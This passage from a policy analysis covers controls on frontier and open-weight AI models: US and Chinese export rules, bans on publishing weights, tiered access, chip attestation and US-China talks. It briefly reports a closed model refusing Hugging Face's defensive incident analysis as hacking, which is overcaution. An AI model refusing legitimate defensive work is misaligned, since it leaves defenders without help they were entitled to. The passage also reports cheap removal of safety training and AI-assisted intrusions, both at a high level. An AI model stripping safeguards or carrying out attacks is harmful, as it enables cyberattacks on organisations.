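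These changes also have drawbacks. Every exempted organisation is another place access can leak from, and consultation takes time that officials may not have if attackers are already using a weakness. Governments outside the favoured group will also object, as the European Commission did to the January 2025 rule. A short list of named organisations, approved in advance, would limit the risk of leaks and could take effect within hours.

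Exemptions would do less for long-term trust. Allies will remember losing the model even if it comes back after eighteen days, and Washington could withdraw an exemption by letter too. Europe built Galileo even though the United States had stopped adding deliberate errors to GPS. A binding agreement with advance notice and a right to keep running a model during a dispute would be more convincing, but it would also prevent the United States from cutting everyone off at once in a real emergency.

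## What else would have to be controlled?

A restriction on closed models stops working once people can download an equally capable model, so a government that wants a longer delay has to deal with open weights as well. It could forbid developers to publish the weights of their strongest models, or discourage companies from using open models from China. Other proposals concern who gets a new model first and what the owners of chips and data centres must check.

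### Forbidding publication

A ban on publishing the strongest models' weights would prevent downloads of future models only. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are already public, and nobody can recall them. But the models that anyone can download would improve much more slowly.

The American government would first have to change its own rules, because the EAR do not apply to published software and technology. Developers would probably challenge the change with the free-speech arguments from the encryption cases. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government prepare to monitor open-weight models and act if they became more capable (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). These models have since become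 more capable, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed.

Current policy favours American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that on 4 August the White House showed the leading AI companies its framework for testing new models before release. The framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It leaves out American open-weight models, although officials may review those later if they make a leap in ability. The exemption therefore applies to models that nobody can withdraw once their weights are released.

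This exemption has mattered little so far because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. For the same reason, an American ban on publication would achieve little by itself. It could stop Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI from publishing their next models, but Moonshot could still publish the next Kimi. American companies that want a model they can run themselves would then have even more reason to choose a Chinese one.

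A ban would also take away models that defenders use. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to analyse and respond to the attack, Just Security reports. A closed model with fewer safeguards might have worked just as well, but Hugging Face would have had to get approval to use it before the attack.

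Extending the restrictions to small models would also hurt countries with few AI chips. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had data centres with AI chips. Elsewhere, people often have to choose between downloading a small model and using a foreign service. A ban on only the strongest weights would not affect the small models that most of these countries can run.

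### Keeping Chinese models out of American companies

Within days of Kimi K3's announcement, American officials were suggesting ways to discourage Americans from using it. One idea was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The department had already examined this in 2025, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on a report by Axios. But the list normally restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads Kimi K3 sends nothing to Moonshot. Just Security calls using export controls on imports "puzzling".

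The president could instead declare a national emergency and prohibit transactions involving Chinese models. Officials also discussed warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation.

The government has adopted much less than this. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the Defense Department and some other agencies had banned Chinese models from government systems by July. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not added the Chinese developers to the Entity List by mid-October. In November, officials were considering a rule that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according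 to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Three people told Reuters the plan was a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing.

| Measure | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on use in government systems | In force at the Defense Department and some other agencies |
| Entity List | Considered, but no listing of these developers known |
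| National-emergency order | Floated, but no order known |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July, but none known |
| Public disclosure by companies | Under discussion |

Two House committees are also investigating companies that use Chinese models. They have written to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and to DoorDash, which sends some internal tasks to Kimi. The Straits Times reports that even a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

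Companies object mainly to losing cheap models that work well enough. After Kimi K3's release, 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and it wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Just Security, which suspects protectionism, argues that companies that say their intellectual property was stolen should complain to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the American market.

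These measures would do almost nothing against misuse, because a criminal in any country could still download the weights and would be unlikely to follow a disclosure rule. They make more sense as a way to keep American businesses from depending on Chinese suppliers, which officials also fear. But warnings and disclosure rules may have little effect on businesses either if the Chinese model costs a fraction of the American one.

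### What China may restrict

Beijing, unlike Washington, can stop the strongest open-weight developers from publishing. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

China already had a way to check models before their release at home. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithm before offering the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing opinion. By April 2025, companies had filed 346 services. Hogue-Spears thinks regulators could add tests of hacking ability to the same procedure without a new legal theory. But the rules cover services, not models, so they do not obviously apply to a company that only posts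 a model for foreigners to download.

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, in Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 bans and 17 licence requirements among them in its guide, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One of the bans would cover technology that generates and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology for discovering software flaws would need a licence.

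The weights, source code and architecture of a large model would also need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would qualify on size. The ranking condition is a sensible addition because, unlike a fixed compute threshold, it adjusts as the most advanced models improve.

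The draft treats the same model differently depending on how it reaches foreigners. This is how the ministry's explanation, which Akin summarises, would apply to a model that needs a licence:

| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They send it questions through a website, an app or a programming interface | No control |
| Its developer has already published the weights | No control |
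| Its developer wants to publish the weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Its developer runs it in its own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Its developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

China would control the transfer of the model but let foreigners keep using it remotely. This is nearly the reverse of what the United States did in June, when it treated foreigners' questions to a model as exports and left published weights unrestricted. China's approach suits a government that wants Chinese companies to keep their foreign customers, and it lets the developer still refuse requests.

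The draft would delay open-weight releases only if officials refuse or slow the automatic licences. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, reports no plan to do so. It reports that the ministry wants to encourage open-source development and says such exports could go ahead once registered. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the licences will just add paperwork or become a new form of control over open models. Even with automatic licences, officials would know what a company is about to publish.

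So far, the controls appear to have added paperwork without stopping releases. Companies have had to register such exports since 16 October, although the list is still a draft. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no earlier revision of the list came with interim registration, and suggests that Beijing is collecting information for its final decision. The ministry took comments until 15 November. On 20 November, Akin's lawyers still considered the scope of the controls unsettled.

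Chinese developers have become more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The draft may explain some of this caution, but not all, since Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3's weights for security reviews in August. The companies also have evidence of misuse to worry them, as the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

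Withholding a model's weights is more dependable than publishing a model with reduced hacking skills, because others can try to train those skills back in. Nobody has yet shown how much work that takes with these models.

Refusing licences would have a downside for China. Its companies won foreign users largely by giving their models away, and Jamison expects Beijing would lose influence if it hoarded the models. But he wrote in July, when reports suggested much tighter limits than the draft contains.

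### Releasing to vetted users first

A developer can also give a new model to a limited group and widen access later, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives defenders a head start but does not stop an open-weight developer from catching up.

Until the summer of 2026, developers chose who could use their models. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies got the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The release of GPT-5.6 fits both accounts, because OpenAI limited access at the government's request, then released the model widely on 9 July after more tests.

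Nobody outside the process can check whether the government treats developers alike. Under the president's order of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for early review, based partly on a classified test of their hacking ability. According to Xinhua, the White House does not plan to publish the August framework either, and companies may disagree with officials about what counts as "state-of-the-art".

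Toh and Jain propose open criteria. They divide AI systems into three tiers:

- Systems for learning have limited abilities. Anyone could use them anonymously, and developers could publish the weights.
- Systems for research and development are stronger. Users would have to register, with stricter checks as the system's abilities increase.
- Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with records of use, and nobody could publish the weights.

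An evaluator would judge each system by its abilities, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record, then assign it the highest tier it reaches on any of these. For example, a company might sell a moderately capable model for teaching programming that can also act for days on outside computers without supervision. Its purpose suggests the first tier and its abilities the second, but its autonomy would push it towards the third.

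The paper's evidence concerns the weakness of safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent under $200 on computing to remove the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They infer, with good support, that people can learn little from testing a published model about the altered versions that will be used. But they only assert that an independent body could sort systems into the tiers consistently, and they report no trial of the scheme. They would also leave it to such bodies to publish the exact criteria, and most of the disputes would be about those criteria.

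Such a scheme grants access based on who users are, what they need and whether anyone will take responsibility for them, rather than on their nationality. It would give the model to a German engineer at a vetted electricity company but not to an anonymous American. Officials combined the two approaches in the June list for Mythos 5, which named only American institutions but let their foreign staff use the model.

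Vetting favours large organisations. A volunteer who maintains an important open-source program, or a researcher at a small university in Kenya, may have a good reason to use a frontier model but no compliance department to fill in the application. Published criteria would at least let them see what to ask for, and an appeal procedure would help more.

### Checks on chips, customers and new models

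Chatham House proposes combining thresholds on the computing power used for training, limits on what people may ask a model and how often, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. It argues that all three together would be much harder for an adversary to get around than one or two.

That is true only of someone who has to pass all three. If the checks are independent and an attacker has an even chance of getting past each one, one attacker in eight would get past them all. But a criminal who runs Kimi K3 on privately owned chips faces none of them. If the chips are rented, the only check is the cloud company's, and a group that needs just 16 chips will look like thousands of other customers. Layers work better against a company that wants to train a frontier model, because it needs so many chips for so long.

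*The Open Weight Paradox* proposes building more of the control into chips. In a method called attestation, a chip produces a signed record of what it is running, which an outsider can verify. The proposal would let attested chips run published models freely but would limit how much computation anyone could do without attestation. It would also use legal liability, tests before release and an international body somewhat like the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, to supplement the hardware controls.

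The case for this rests on the paper's claim that restrictions push people into hidden channels. Its evidence shows that people evade bans, but not that a ban on publishing weights would increase the total danger, because no government has tried one. The claim that hardware checks would reduce the danger is also untested. Chips already in use lack them, and the paper lists old hardware and civil liberties among the problems to solve.

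The paper offers the limit on computation as one remedy for people who strip the safeguards from a model, but also says that stripping them takes negligible computing power. At $3 per chip-hour, the $200 that Toh and Jain mention would pay for about 67 hours on one H100, or roughly 10²⁰ operations, which is a millionth of 10²⁶. A limit low enough to prevent people from stripping safeguards would also stop nearly all ordinary work.

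Both papers accept that safeguards can be removed for very little money, but they reach opposite conclusions about open weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that researchers also removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model, paying less than 20 cents to train it further through the company's own service. Restricting downloads would therefore address only part of the problem. Toh and Jain reply to this kind of argument that the company can detect the abuse and cut off the customer. They are right on this point, because nobody can do either when the model is a file on someone else's computer.

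Congress is considering parts of these schemes. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that advanced chips stay where their licence allows. The House has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators are weighing chip tracking and closer alignment with allies' rules, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). These bills would mostly help against chip smuggling and rental.

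Tests before release would apply to the models themselves. MacCarthy suggests that cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face should host a foreign open-weight model only if it has passed American safety tests. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours an industry body under government supervision. Legitimate businesses would probably comply, but anyone else could download the model from a site in another country.

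It is also unclear how a strong open-weight model could pass. Auditors who test it with its safeguards on will approve a model whose safeguards any user can remove. If they test it without safeguards, they will have to fail every model with dangerous abilities, which amounts to a ban on publishing such models. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, so testing before release is possible. But they had no power to stop the release, which came on 27 July, eleven days after Moonshot announced the model.

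### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

A limit on open weights would work much better if both countries adopted it. Together they control most of the computing power for frontier models, so an agreement would cover nearly every developer close to the frontier. It would also be unusually easy to monitor, because leading companies publish their models openly, while inspectors might struggle to find a secret training run. However, a single violation of the agreement, or a theft, would release the weights for good.

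The US and Chinese governments are far from such an agreement. In September presidents Trump and Xi announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement that calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and a Chinese government statement that calls it AI. Neither statement mentioned limits on publishing or exporting models.

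Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he expected the two countries to use a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government seems to have announced an agreement on model releases from that meeting. Shared test methods would still be useful, because a limit that applied only to models above some level of danger would need tests that both sides accept.

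The two countries both have an interest in keeping attack tools from criminals, and the Chinese ministry gave misuse by non-state groups as a reason for its October draft. But MacCarthy writes that each fears the other will use its models to attack critical networks, and that Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's software because of alleged surveillance. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the United States issued its rule on rented chips. China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" the next day, saying the rule violated understandings between the two countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.
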